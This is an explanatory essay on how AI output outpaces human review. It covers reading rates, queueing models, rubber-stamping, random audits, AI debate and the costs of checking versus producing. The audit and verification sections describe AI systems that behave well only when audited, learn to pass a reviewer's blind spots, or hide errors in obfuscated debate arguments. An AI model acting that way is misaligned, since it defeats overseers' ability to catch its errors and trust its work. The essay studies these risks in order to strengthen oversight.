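# When AI systems decide faster than people can review

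## The problem, its size and the ways of responding

Human oversight of AI usually means that a person reads and judges what a system produces, and systems now produce a great deal. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a language model, and the independent firm Artificial Analysis tested it on tasks in office work, coding and science. At its highest effort setting, the model generated 54.3 million tokens during the tests, according to the firm's page *GPT-6 Astra*. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of an English word, so this is roughly 41 million words, or more than 80,000 printed pages. One person reading at an ordinary speed for forty hours a week would need about 71 weeks to finish, but OpenAI released the model's successor within twelve weeks.

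A tempo mismatch exists when a machine produces decisions or work faster than the people responsible can understand and judge them. It matters much more for code about to go live, a diagnosis or a payment, where somebody is answerable for the result, than for a test transcript that nobody has to read in full. Under this pressure, review may slow the work down, become routine approval or be handed to other machines. People may also find ways to reorganise review so that it still catches errors. Much depends on how well people monitor systems that rarely fail, and on whether checking AI-produced work takes less effort than producing it.

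### Two early arguments

This worry is decades older than today's AI systems. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) disputed the reassuring belief, common in his day, that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, and that its makers can therefore always step in and change its course. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had given the name cybernetics to the study of control in machines and living things. His counterexample was a checkers program that adjusted its own weighting of pieces and positions by going back over past games. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it, though nobody would have called it cleverer than him in general. At chess, such programs were still only fair amateurs.

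Wiener grants that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but nothing guarantees that they will understand it before it acts. Within a limited field, machines already work much faster than people, so a machine no more intelligent than its makers can finish its task long before they grasp what it was doing. They can still criticise it, but too late to matter. To prevent disasters, human understanding therefore has to develop in step with the machine's performance (*pari passu*, in Wiener's phrase). The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. Wiener's argument applies even to a narrow machine, provided it is fast.

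An off switch does not resolve Wiener's concern, because a person has to know when to use it. Wiener compares the overseer to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but send back no sense of position, and who therefore cannot stand. He also imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Six months is a long time for a machine, so the example shows that the danger depends on how fast harm builds up compared with how fast news of it reaches someone able to act.

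Wiener offered reasoning and parables but little evidence, and his demand that people's understanding keep pace with the machine may be stricter than safety requires. He also suggested an alternative: if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they should make sure beforehand that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined this difficulty in chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. She observed that designers who see the operator as the unreliable part automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, those tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and automation prepares people badly for both.

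Skills fade without use, so in an emergency an expert who has spent months watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this. By then the process is also behaving abnormally, so controlling it takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge also passed on a concern that the first generation of monitors was relying on knowledge gained from manual control, which their successors would never acquire.

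Monitoring is no easier, because people cannot keep their attention for long on a display where little happens, as laboratory studies had already shown. Bainbridge had a further objection that applies even to an observer who never tires. If engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer will make it faster than a person, weighing more factors by more exact criteria, so nobody can check such decisions one by one as they happen. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable overall. If the plant uses a computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is also unclear why the operator should overrule the computer when they disagree. Bainbridge called this monitoring an "impossible task". She also cites a study by A. R. Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators went on making the decisions themselves and had to check the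 computer as well.

Her argument depends on checking in real time against written rules. The work of today's language models differs in both respects. Checking a legal memo or a software design is harder because there is often no complete rule to compare it with. But the timing is easier, because a memo, unlike a reactor, can wait until someone is free to review it.

### How wide the gap is

People read more slowly than they tend to think. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. Training will not increase this speed much. Brysbaert cites a review by Keith Rayner and colleagues, which explained that nobody can read at more than 1,000 words a minute without losing much of the sense, because the eye takes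 in only a little text each time it pauses and needs time to move on.

A realistic speed for a leading AI model is 100 tokens a second, or 100 × 60 × 0.75 = 4,500 words a minute. If each person reads 238 words a minute, 19 people would have to read at the same time to keep up with one instance, or running copy, of the model. The table applies the same calculation to output speeds that Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed in early November 2026.

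| Model and effort setting | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Readers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 67 | 3,015 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 89 | 4,005 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 94 | 4,230 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max) | 139 | 6,255 | 26 |
| Celeris-1, the fastest listed | 1,581 | 71,145 | 299 |

If the instance runs day and night, nineteen people must be reading at all times, which requires a staff of about 80 working forty hours a week. The number reading at any one time would fall to 15 with uncommonly fast readers, at 300 words a minute, and rise to 26 with slow ones, at 175.

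Such figures measure reading, which is only the first step in judging. They overstate the burden where the text is repetitive or nobody needs it, and understate it where a reader has to stop and think. They also depend on what counts as the output. In the same listing, Claude Opus 5.5 at its maximum setting worked for more than ten minutes before starting its answer, which it then wrote in about five seconds. If it generated text at the same rate throughout, it produced some 44,000 words before the answer, which would take about three hours to read. A reviewer who looks only at the answer has little to read but sees very little of how the model reached it.

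### Speed, number and difficulty

AI systems can outpace their human reviewers because each decision is fast, because many instances work at once, or because each item is difficult to judge. The number of reviewers an organisation needs is the number of instances, times the items each one delivers per hour, times the hours a person needs to judge one item.

In Artificial Analysis' tests, GPT-6 Astra takes 19.2 minutes per task at its highest effort setting and 3.1 minutes at its lowest. If ten instances work without pause on similar tasks, and a person needs fifteen minutes to judge each result, the highest setting produces about 31 results an hour, enough to keep eight reviewers busy. The lowest setting produces about 194 results an hour, enough for 48 reviewers. The results are also poorer at the lowest setting, where the model scores 43 on the firm's index, compared with 57 at the highest.

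Speed alone makes human review impossible when the harm is over before anyone can react, as in the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Much AI work is far slower. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* had Claude Fable 5.2 in first place, and at its maximum setting that model took 41.5 minutes a task. One person could probably monitor one such instance, but hundreds would be a problem, and extra instances are cheap. A million output tokens from the model cost $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and take a person more than 52 hours to read, which works out to about 76 cents per hour of reading.

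Difficulty is the least visible of the three, because a hard item can be short. Even with plain prose, reading speed depends on the reader's purpose. The reading researcher Ronald Carver, whose estimates Brysbaert reviews, estimated that people read at 200 words a minute to pass a test and at 138 to memorise. A reviewer may need days to check an argument that they could not have produced, however short it is. Review capacity, the number of items that the available people can examine in a given time, therefore means little without a stated standard of examination. A team might clear 200 items a day by glancing at them but only 20 by working through them, and it is easy to quote the larger figure.

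The causes call for different remedies. Hiring more reviewers helps when there are too many decisions to review, but not when a decision takes effect in a millisecond. It helps with difficult decisions only if the new reviewers can understand them.

### Where the person stands

Three terms describe a person's role in such a system. With a human in the loop, nothing takes effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person watching it steps in. With a human out of the loop, no person judges individual cases, so the organisation has in effect delegated the decision, or the checking of it, to a machine.

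The effect of a tempo mismatch depends on the person's position. When the person is in the loop, the mismatch causes delay because the machine has to wait. When the person is on the loop, the machine keeps going while they work out what is happening, and their silence counts as consent. To prevent harm, they have to notice a problem, understand it and act in time. Wiener's example was a driver who sees the danger and reacts, but has already hit the wall. A person out of the loop neither delays the machine nor consents to its actions, and learns of a mistake from its consequences.

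Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when its risks require it, and they measure its success by how much it reduces harm. They point out that people can intervene only if they have both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to change it. An organisation chart doesn't show whether they have either. A person who approves every item without examining it in a way that could change the outcome is rubber-stamping, and is in the loop only nominally. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people bear responsibility for harm they had no means to prevent.

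Oversight also differs by time scale. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient works in real time. A developer who tracks the system's error rates over weeks and then retrains it acts too late to help those patients, but may prevent many later mistakes. So people can have some control over a system's overall pattern of errors without reviewing each case. This kind of control is worth much more when single errors are small and repairable than when one of them can be ruinous.

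### What can give way

When work arrives faster than people can judge it, an organisation can slow the machine down. Bainbridge thought that where an operator must follow the details, the computer has to use methods and work at a rate the operator can follow, even if that is technically inefficient. For text, that rate is about five tokens a second for each reader, a twentieth of the speed assumed above, and few buyers of a fast system will accept it for long. Alternatively, the organisation can run the machine at full speed and let a queue grow. This maintains the standard of review but adds a delay, which is acceptable for a research report but not for an aircraft in flight.

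Reviewers can also look less closely. Carver put skimming at 450 words a minute, a speed at which ten people could skim what nineteen could read. Brysbaert doubts that reading has as many distinct modes as Carver proposed, and finds evidence only for a difference between reading a text and scanning it. Nobody has to decide to look less closely, so this may well be the usual response, and nothing obvious stops it from becoming rubber-stamping. Making people record what they have checked is a weak defence. Bainbridge noted that operators who had to log instrument readings could write down the numbers without noticing what they were.

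Checking only a sample allows each sampled item to be reviewed properly. A single reader could properly read one item in nineteen, and would soon find a recurring fault. The other eighteen take effect without review, so a rare and serious error will probably get through.

The organisation can also have another machine do the checking. Bainbridge regarded automatic alarms as essential for rare faults because people are poor at watching for them. She also saw that somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, and that a person who has never known it to fail will not be checking for this.

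The remaining possibility is to limit in advance what the machine may do. Bainbridge wanted plants to shut down automatically where stopping is simple and cheap. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever the expense. If engineers could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. Such a limit may be a hard block, which the operator cannot override, or a soft block, which the operator can. Either way, people make the judgement earlier, when they have time to think but must guess what the machine will meet. Bainbridge did not expect them to foresee everything. She observed that written procedures cannot cover every possibility and that plants kept operators to fill the gaps.

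## Theory: what happens when work arrives faster than it can be reviewed

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes what happens when an organisation keeps its standard of review and lets work wait. The arrival rate is the number of items that come in per day, and the service rate is the number a reviewer can finish per day when there is always work waiting. Utilisation is the arrival rate divided by the service rate. In the simplest model, items arrive at random moments, one reviewer takes them in order, and review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The mean time from an item's arrival to the end of its review is then 1/(service rate − arrival rate).

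Suppose the reviewer can review 12 items a day. With 10 arrivals a day, an item spends 1/(12 − 10), or half a day, in the system. With 11.5 arrivals it spends two days, so 15% more work makes the delay four times as long. Utilisation has risen from 83% to 96%, which leaves the reviewer almost no spare time to clear items that arrive together. With 30 arrivals the formula no longer applies, because the queue never reaches a steady state. The backlog grows by 18 items a day, and after 20 working days a new item has 360 others ahead of it, which is 30 days' work.

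The delay also depends on how much review times vary. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the mean wait before a review begins:

utilisation/(1 − utilisation) × (1 + c²)/2 × mean review time

Here c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean. It equals 1 in the simplest model. If every review took the same time, it would be 0 and the wait would be half as long.

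AI assistance can therefore shorten the average task and still lengthen the queue. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes about an hour by hand. With AI, a person spends half an hour checking a draft, but in 15% of cases an error slips through and later takes more than two hours to repair. The average falls to 51 minutes, while c² rises from 0.10 to 1.25. If a task arrives every two hours on average, the formula gives a wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 with AI. At nine tasks every ten hours, the wait is about 5 hours by hand and 3 with AI. For a team that is already overloaded, AI can stabilise the queue only if checking plus expected repairs takes less human time than doing the task by hand, however fast the machine writes its draft.

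### How to spend 240 minutes

In this illustrative example, 30 items arrive in a day and 3 are defective. The reviewer has 240 minutes and a full review takes 20, so only 12 items can get one, and somebody has to decide how to use the reviewer's time. The chance of catching a defect in t minutes is 0.9(1 − e^(−t/10)), which comes to 50% after 8 minutes and 78% after 20. Each extra minute adds less to that chance, and on average one defect in ten escapes however long the reviewer looks. Bartolucci and Vivo assume a curve of the same shape.

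The table gives the expected number of defects caught, assuming the 12 riskiest-looking items contain 70% of the defects. In the last column, the reviewer can catch nothing in under 10 minutes, and the curve is unchanged after that.

| Use of the 240 minutes | Caught, original curve | Caught, nothing before 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Skim all 30 for 8 minutes each | 1.5 | 0 |
| Review a random 24 for 10 minutes each | 1.4 | 1.4 |
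| Fully review a random 12 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fully review the riskiest 12 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Give the riskiest 12 15.5 minutes each and the rest 3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

On the original curve, skimming all 30 items catches more defects than fully reviewing 12 chosen at random, because a reviewer finds less in ten more minutes on a half-read item than in the first ten on a new one. Choosing the 12 by risk catches more than skimming only if they contain at least 64% of the defects. If a reviewer needs ten minutes just to understand an item, as they might with a proof or a change to unfamiliar code, skimming catches nothing, but all 30 items will still be logged as reviewed.

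The best response therefore depends on how many more defects reviewers catch when they spend longer on each item. An organisation that has never measured this cannot tell whether its reviewers are saving time sensibly or rubber-stamping. A full review of all 30 items would catch 2.3 defects, far more than any option in the table, but would take 600 minutes.

### Why review becomes nominal

Reviewers may have good reason to check less when the queue is long. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer glances at each draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and examines it only if that chance exceeds a threshold. The threshold equals the value of the reviewer's time divided by the product of the review's effectiveness and the harm from a missed error. In a congested queue, every minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so the reviewer's time becomes more valuable and the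 threshold goes up. In one example, it rises from 11% to 33% when risky drafts become more common, so a rational reviewer doesn't examine even drafts that have almost a one-in-three chance of containing an error.

That reviewer at least takes the harm from missed errors into account. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) describes institutions with worse incentives, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone may submit work. Naito argues that review becomes rubber-stamping when the load (submissions times the time each one needs) persistently exceeds the reviewers' capacity and three conditions hold: the reviewers or their organisation are blamed for errors, capacity grows slowly, and submitters can use AI to produce more at almost no cost. Submitters then have little reason to reduce the load, and the reviewers and their organisation can't reduce it themselves.

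Feedback does not correct this, because institutions respond to the errors they find. In the 30-item example, moving from full review to skimming cuts the defects found from 2.3 to 1.5 and more than doubles those missed, from 0.7 to 1.5. A manager who sees only the number found would think quality had improved. Naito's earlier paper, *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), concludes that the penalties that should restrain output do not take effect while risk builds, until the damage appears as a sudden shock. M. C. Elish calls a reviewer who is left with the blame a "moral crumple zone".

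Naito's evidence that time pressure weakens review comes from a study of US patent examiners by Frakes and Wasserman. When a promotion cut the hours allotted to each application, the examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

Hiring more reviewers gives only temporary relief if the load keeps compounding. Naito calculates that at 30% annual growth, doubling capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years, and permanently removing 95% of the load postpones it by 11.4 years. He therefore prefers to limit what enters review, for example by capping the number of submissions per verified person. This would protect reviewers' time, but if demand kept compounding, the share of demand they could accept would shrink towards zero.

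The argument follows from its premises, but Naito has not calibrated them against any real institution. It fails if review capacity can compound as fast as the workload does. Naito doubts that AI checkers could achieve this, because a person accountable for the result would have to check their work. That objection is much weaker in fields where a mechanical test can establish correctness, and he excludes those fields from his argument.

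Reviewers' incentive to check carefully can weaken even when they have enough time. Suppose examining an item takes effort worth $5 and the employer pays for each defect found. If one item in ten is defective, $50 per defect covers the effort, but if one in a thousand is, the payment has to be $5,000. Naito cites a model by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists some options for such an employer: delay adopting the better system, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

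### Fixed budgets for checking

A shortage of checking also limits systems that search for new knowledge. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses a loop in which a model generates candidates, such as proofs or molecules, a verifier accepts or rejects them, and the model retrains on those accepted. If the verifier checks every candidate, the number the system can process is its budget divided by the cost of generating and checking one. With a budget of 1,000, a generation cost of 1 and a checking cost of 99, the system can process 10 candidates. Halving the generation cost leaves the number at 10, while halving the checking cost raises it to 19.

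A system could instead generate many candidates and check only the most promising. Avestimehr and colleagues give no general rule for dividing the budget this way, because the best division depends on how well the system can rank candidates before checking them. Similarly, choosing by risk helped the 30-item reviewer only if the ranking was good enough.

Checking also has to become stricter as discoveries run out. Suppose 10% of candidates are valid and new, 50% are invalid, and the rest repeat earlier finds. If the verifier accepts 90% of the valid candidates, it can accept at most 2% of the invalid ones to keep them to a tenth of the new material accepted. If the share of valid, new candidates drops to 1% while the invalid share stays at 50%, that limit falls to 0.2%. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. A verifier that was good enough at the start can later fill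 the collection with errors even if its error rates haven't changed, and retraining may then make the model repeat those errors.

### Oversight saturation

Many organisations now run several AI agents (systems that plan and act over many steps) together. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "oversight saturation" for when such agents act faster and in greater numbers than their overseers can follow. Repeated approval requests wear people down until they approve by reflex. Reviewers also come to trust the output too much, and over time may lose the skill to judge it. All this can happen long before a failure gets past them.

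Adding agents can increase both the number of items to review and the time each review takes. Ten agents that can all message one another form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. The reasoning behind one decision may be spread across conversations between several pairs, so a reviewer has to piece it together from separate records.

Reviewers can be overloaded without a visible queue building up, because approving requests faster keeps the queue short. Reid and colleagues therefore want organisations to track how long reviewers spend on each request, how often they overrule the system and how many deliberately planted errors they catch, as well as how long requests have been waiting. They also recommend a maximum load per reviewer. When requests exceed it, the organisation has to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

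### Where the assumptions fail

The 30-item example assumes that reviewers work equally well throughout, but people tire. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) deals with systems that decide which cases to pass to a person. Its method, FALCON, accounts for the person becoming less accurate as they review more cases, and it outperformed methods that assume steady accuracy. However, the tests used simulated people, and every case tired them equally. Review capacity can also rise with practice or better tools, so a limit measured once will soon be out of date.

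Errors are also often related. Reid and colleagues point out that many agents started from one specification can all reproduce the same flaw. This doesn't change the expected catches in the table, but it does change the range of outcomes. A full review of a random 12 items has a 68% chance of catching at least one of the three defects. If all three come from one flaw, finding one may expose the others. But if the reviewer doesn't recognise that kind of flaw, they will miss all three, along with any defects it causes tomorrow.

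Counting defects also treats them all as equally serious. A 1% chance of error in a $1 million payment is an expected loss of $10,000, a hundred times the expected loss from a 10% chance of error in a $1,000 payment. Reviewers should rank items by the probability of error multiplied by the harm it would cause, so an item that is unlikely to be wrong may still belong at the top of the list.

The queueing formula also doesn't account for whether anyone can undo a decision. When a machine acts first and people review afterwards, a bad decision stays in force for the half-day or two-day delay before anyone finds it. Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and keep human review for those that are irreversible or have large effects. This requires someone to classify the actions correctly in advance.

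### Random audits

A random audit thoroughly examines a small, unpredictable share of the work. Auditors can use it to estimate how often errors occur. If they examine 300 randomly chosen items and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the items are wrong, provided they would have recognised an error. But if one item in a thousand is wrong, a sample of 300 will contain no errors about three times in four.

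Audits can also deter people, including those whose work nobody examines. Suppose an employee can save $50 of effort by skipping a required step, auditors examine one item in 20, and they notice a skipped step 80% of the time. The chance of being caught is 4%, so with a penalty above $1,250, skipping the step loses money on average. The employee cannot tell which items the auditors will choose, and so has a reason to do all of them properly. Deterrence works only if the employee knows about the audits, believes the penalty will be imposed, and can choose whether to skip the step, because a penalty does little to prevent honest mistakes.

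The more someone stands to gain from a submission, the stronger the deterrent has to be. Naito calculates this for a mandatory wait instead of a fine. If a submission is worth 10,000 to someone whose time is worth 30 an hour, only a wait of more than 333 hours would deter them. A small fine or short wait discourages people who submit masses of nearly worthless material, but not people with a lot to gain.

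None of this carries over directly to machines. Reid and colleagues note that dismissal and liability do not deter AI agents, whose identities may also be short-lived. A penalty can still deter the company that runs the agent, if investigators can trace the action to that company and the company can change the system. Otherwise the audit's findings have to change the machine's later behaviour, usually through retraining. The machine must also be unable to tell an audit from ordinary work, or it may learn to behave well only when audited.

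Retraining also rewards whatever the auditors fail to notice, so Reid and colleagues advise developers to keep safety monitors' scores out of the agents' training. But if no findings ever reach training, the audit loses one of its main ways of improving the agents. A developer could train on the findings from some audits and keep others separate, to see whether the agent has improved or has only learned to pass audits.

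Auditing machines has one advantage over auditing people, which is that a fault in one copy is probably present in the others, so a single finding can lead to fixing thousands of copies. But an update can make the earlier evidence out of date just as quickly.

An organisation can also audit its human reviewers by planting known errors among the items they review. People respond to penalties for missing errors, but no penalty will enable a reviewer with 240 minutes to do 600 minutes of work.

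## Theory: when checking is cheaper than producing

How long a review takes depends partly on the kind of problem, and some answers are far easier to check than to find. The prime factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97. Confirming this takes one multiplication, but finding the factors by trying each prime from 2 upward takes 23 divisions. The difference grows quickly as the numbers get larger. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them. Checking a proposed answer takes a split second, but finding one is practically impossible. A sudoku with 51 blank cells has more than 10^48 possible fillings, but checking a finished grid only requires looking through its 27 rows, columns and boxes.

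In complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, a yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate. A certificate is evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length). For the question "does this sudoku have a solution?", a completed grid is a certificate. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Every question in P is also in NP. No one has proved whether every question in NP is also in P, which is known as the P versus NP problem, but most specialists expect the answer to be no.

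Anyone who can check answers can also produce them, by proposing candidates and testing each one until one passes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training language models, points out that the extra work of producing an answer, compared with checking one, is therefore the search. The P versus NP problem is whether a cleverer method can always avoid that search.

Even a proof that P and NP differ would have little bearing on most AI-produced work. It would show that for some questions in NP, no method is fast on every instance, but ordinary instances might still be easy. Questions in NP are also guaranteed a short certificate only when the answer is "yes". A single failing input is enough to show that a program has a bug, but there is often no comparably short way to show that it has none. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, too many for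 anyone to try. The theory does not cover essays and business plans, because nobody has written down an exact test of a good one.

### The case for cheap checking

The optimistic case rests more on experience than on theorems. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, has argued that in almost every field of research and development, people can recognise good work much more easily than they can produce it. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea they would never have had, and testing a graphics chip is much easier than building one. For software, however, he says the reviewer should be able to run the program, get clear explanations of it and see good tests.

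A second AI could make checking easier still. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike accepts that people could not reliably evaluate an entire code base written by a model, because it might contain many subtle bugs. But if another model flags a possible bug, checking whether it is real is much easier than finding it.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into a procedure. Two AIs answer a question and then take turns criticising each other's statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The paper's central claim is that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

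Counting primes shows how this could work. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,499 primes below one million, which is one too many. Bob objects, so she has to say how many there are in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob picks out a wrong one. She then has to divide that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check that Alice's figures add up and test whether that number is prime, instead of counting all the primes below one million.

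Irving and colleagues work out how far this can go by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time program. By itself, the program can answer questions in P. If an AI supplies evidence, the program can answer questions in NP, where there is some statement *x* that the judge will correctly accept. If an opponent can reply, there must be an *x* that the judge accepts whatever reply *y* the opponent makes. More rounds extend the range to PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP and probably much more.

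Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only" because the results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. The honest debater might need an exponential number of steps to defend a true answer. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent that uses exponentially many.

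Debate could also save the judge a great deal of reading. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a computation built from simple logical steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. With 2^20 steps, about a million, the judge reads only 23 bits, of which 20 identify the step Bob chose and 3 give its result and two inputs. This works only if Bob can find the faulty step and the judge can assess it without error. A doctor who reads two AIs' arguments about a treatment has no exact rule for checking each step, as the judge of a logical circuit does.

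Cheap checks also help AI systems to improve. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that AI is easier to train on a task the easier its solutions are to verify, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The ideal task has five properties:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking one takes seconds;
- a computer can check many at once;
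- the result closely tracks the solution's real quality;
- it ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a given size. Google's AlphaEvolve system works on problems of this kind by making and checking many guesses.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. But he observes that benchmarks become popular only if they are easy to check, so this record is weak evidence about tasks that lack a good check. If he is right, AI will improve fastest on the tasks that least need human review.

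### The reply: flaws that nobody is looking for

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks that Christiano greatly overestimates how well people can check work. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024), he says he expects that close research into almost anything in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, would reveal defects that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. But he did not know to look for them when shopping, so the manufacturers had no reason to fix them. He predicts that people who delegate AI safety research to AI without knowing what to pay attention to will likewise get work that is bad in ways they cannot see.

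Wentworth doesn't count such defects systematically, and one commenter said that when they learned more about popular products, they mostly found clever ideas they had missed. The argument about expertise is stronger because it doesn't depend on how common defects are. A novice can see that a program runs, but may not think to ask whether another programmer could modify it later. Even when a product fails, it may not be clear whose work was bad. In an example from the discussion of Wentworth's essay, 100 workers each make one part of a product that works only if every part does. If it fails, finding the faulty part is a large and expensive project of its own.

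Reviewers catch a smaller share of flaws when work is optimised to pass their review. Suppose that flaws come in ten equally common kinds, and a reviewer can recognise eight of them. In ordinary work, the reviewer catches 80% of the flaws. But if the producer keeps revising until the reviewer stops objecting, the only flaws left are of the two kinds the reviewer cannot recognise, so the reviewer catches none of them. This can happen even if the producer does not intend to deceive. Training an AI on a reviewer's approval can have the same effect.

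Debate has a related weakness. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, describe "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater makes a long argument containing an error that is very hard to locate. Suppose Alice says that a huge number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into a million ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but her opponent, Bob, would have to factorise the number to find out which. Bob could run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but most arguments have no such shortcut.

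*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a partial remedy, in which Bob estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true instead of having to find the false one. The result concerns idealised debaters and leaves open whether people could judge such debates well.

### Easier than producing, or easy enough

Much of this dispute conflates the claim that checking is easier than producing with the claim that checking is easy enough to rely on. Both sides can be right about the refrigerator. Wentworth may have missed many defects when he bought it, but building a better one himself would have been far harder.

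Christiano's best answer is that a client can choose what to accept. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Writing a program that stops is trivial, so here producing is easier than checking. But a client who can't see whether a program will stop can ask for a simpler one. Deliberately hidden flaws may also be easy to recognise once somebody points them out. Christiano looked at some results from a contest for C programs that conceal malicious behaviour, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly with that help. If a critic can find the flaw, the human reviewer only has to judge that objection.

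The client still does not know when to stop looking for flaws. After critics find nine and programmers fix them, a tenth may remain. Sending back unclear work does not protect against work that looks clear but is wrong. A high catch rate is also not enough if one missed flaw would be ruinous. A reviewer with a 99% chance of catching each of 100 independent flaws has a 63% chance of missing at least one.

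Christiano's argument is therefore persuasive for most ordinary work, where people can find and fix mistakes later. It is much weaker for a system that must not fail even once. A reviewer of such a system has to establish that it has no serious flaws, and people's success in recognising good papers and chips is poor evidence that they can do that.

### The parts of verification cost

A reviewer has to know what a piece of work was supposed to do before judging it. In principle, formal verification tools can prove that a program meets its specification, but one objection in the discussion of Wentworth's essay is that writing the specification can take as much work as writing the program. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) includes this work in a simple model of human effort. Even with a perfect automatic check, the person still has to decide what they want, and the effort this takes is proportional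 to how much of the task is new. Without such a check, they must also review the result. If a project would take 100 hours by hand, a fifth of it is new, and review takes 30 hours, the person still spends 50 hours on it, however quickly the AI works.

Following someone's reasoning can take more effort than producing it. According to *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), an essay on research that people largely delegate to AI, reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing one. A programmer works out the logic while writing, but a reviewer has to reconstruct it from the finished code and then decide whether each surprise is a mistake or just another way of doing the same thing. The essay presents this as a general rule without measuring it, and it is surely false when the reviewer can test the script by running it once.

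Scientific papers have the same problem. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that authors start with a network of claims, evidence and assumptions and turn it into prose, from which every reader has to rebuild the network. Ma proposes that authors also publish the network itself, as a "blueprint" in which readers can inspect each link separately. If this takes the author five hours and saves each reader two, it saves time overall once three people have read the paper. Ma has built a prototype. However, a blueprint helps only if the author records the real structure of the argument, and an AI could presumably produce a plausible blueprint as easily as a plausible paper.

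Checking facts against the world is often slow, however fast the checker reads. Wei points out that anyone can invent a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Even where the evidence already exists, collecting it costs money. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that checking misleading articles with an AI agent cost 3 to 169 times as much as generating them.

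The last part is establishing that nothing is missing, and a quick check can give false confidence about this. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) uses the sum 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. A person who works out only the last digit can reject 138 at once, but not 137. This test would catch about nine in ten random errors, but none from a source whose errors are always multiples of ten. By contrast, checking a solution to a logic puzzle against every constraint catches every error. A check is also useless if its result does not affect the decision. In some of the paper's tests on logical constraints, language models adopted 93 to 100% of the proposed answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to judge them.

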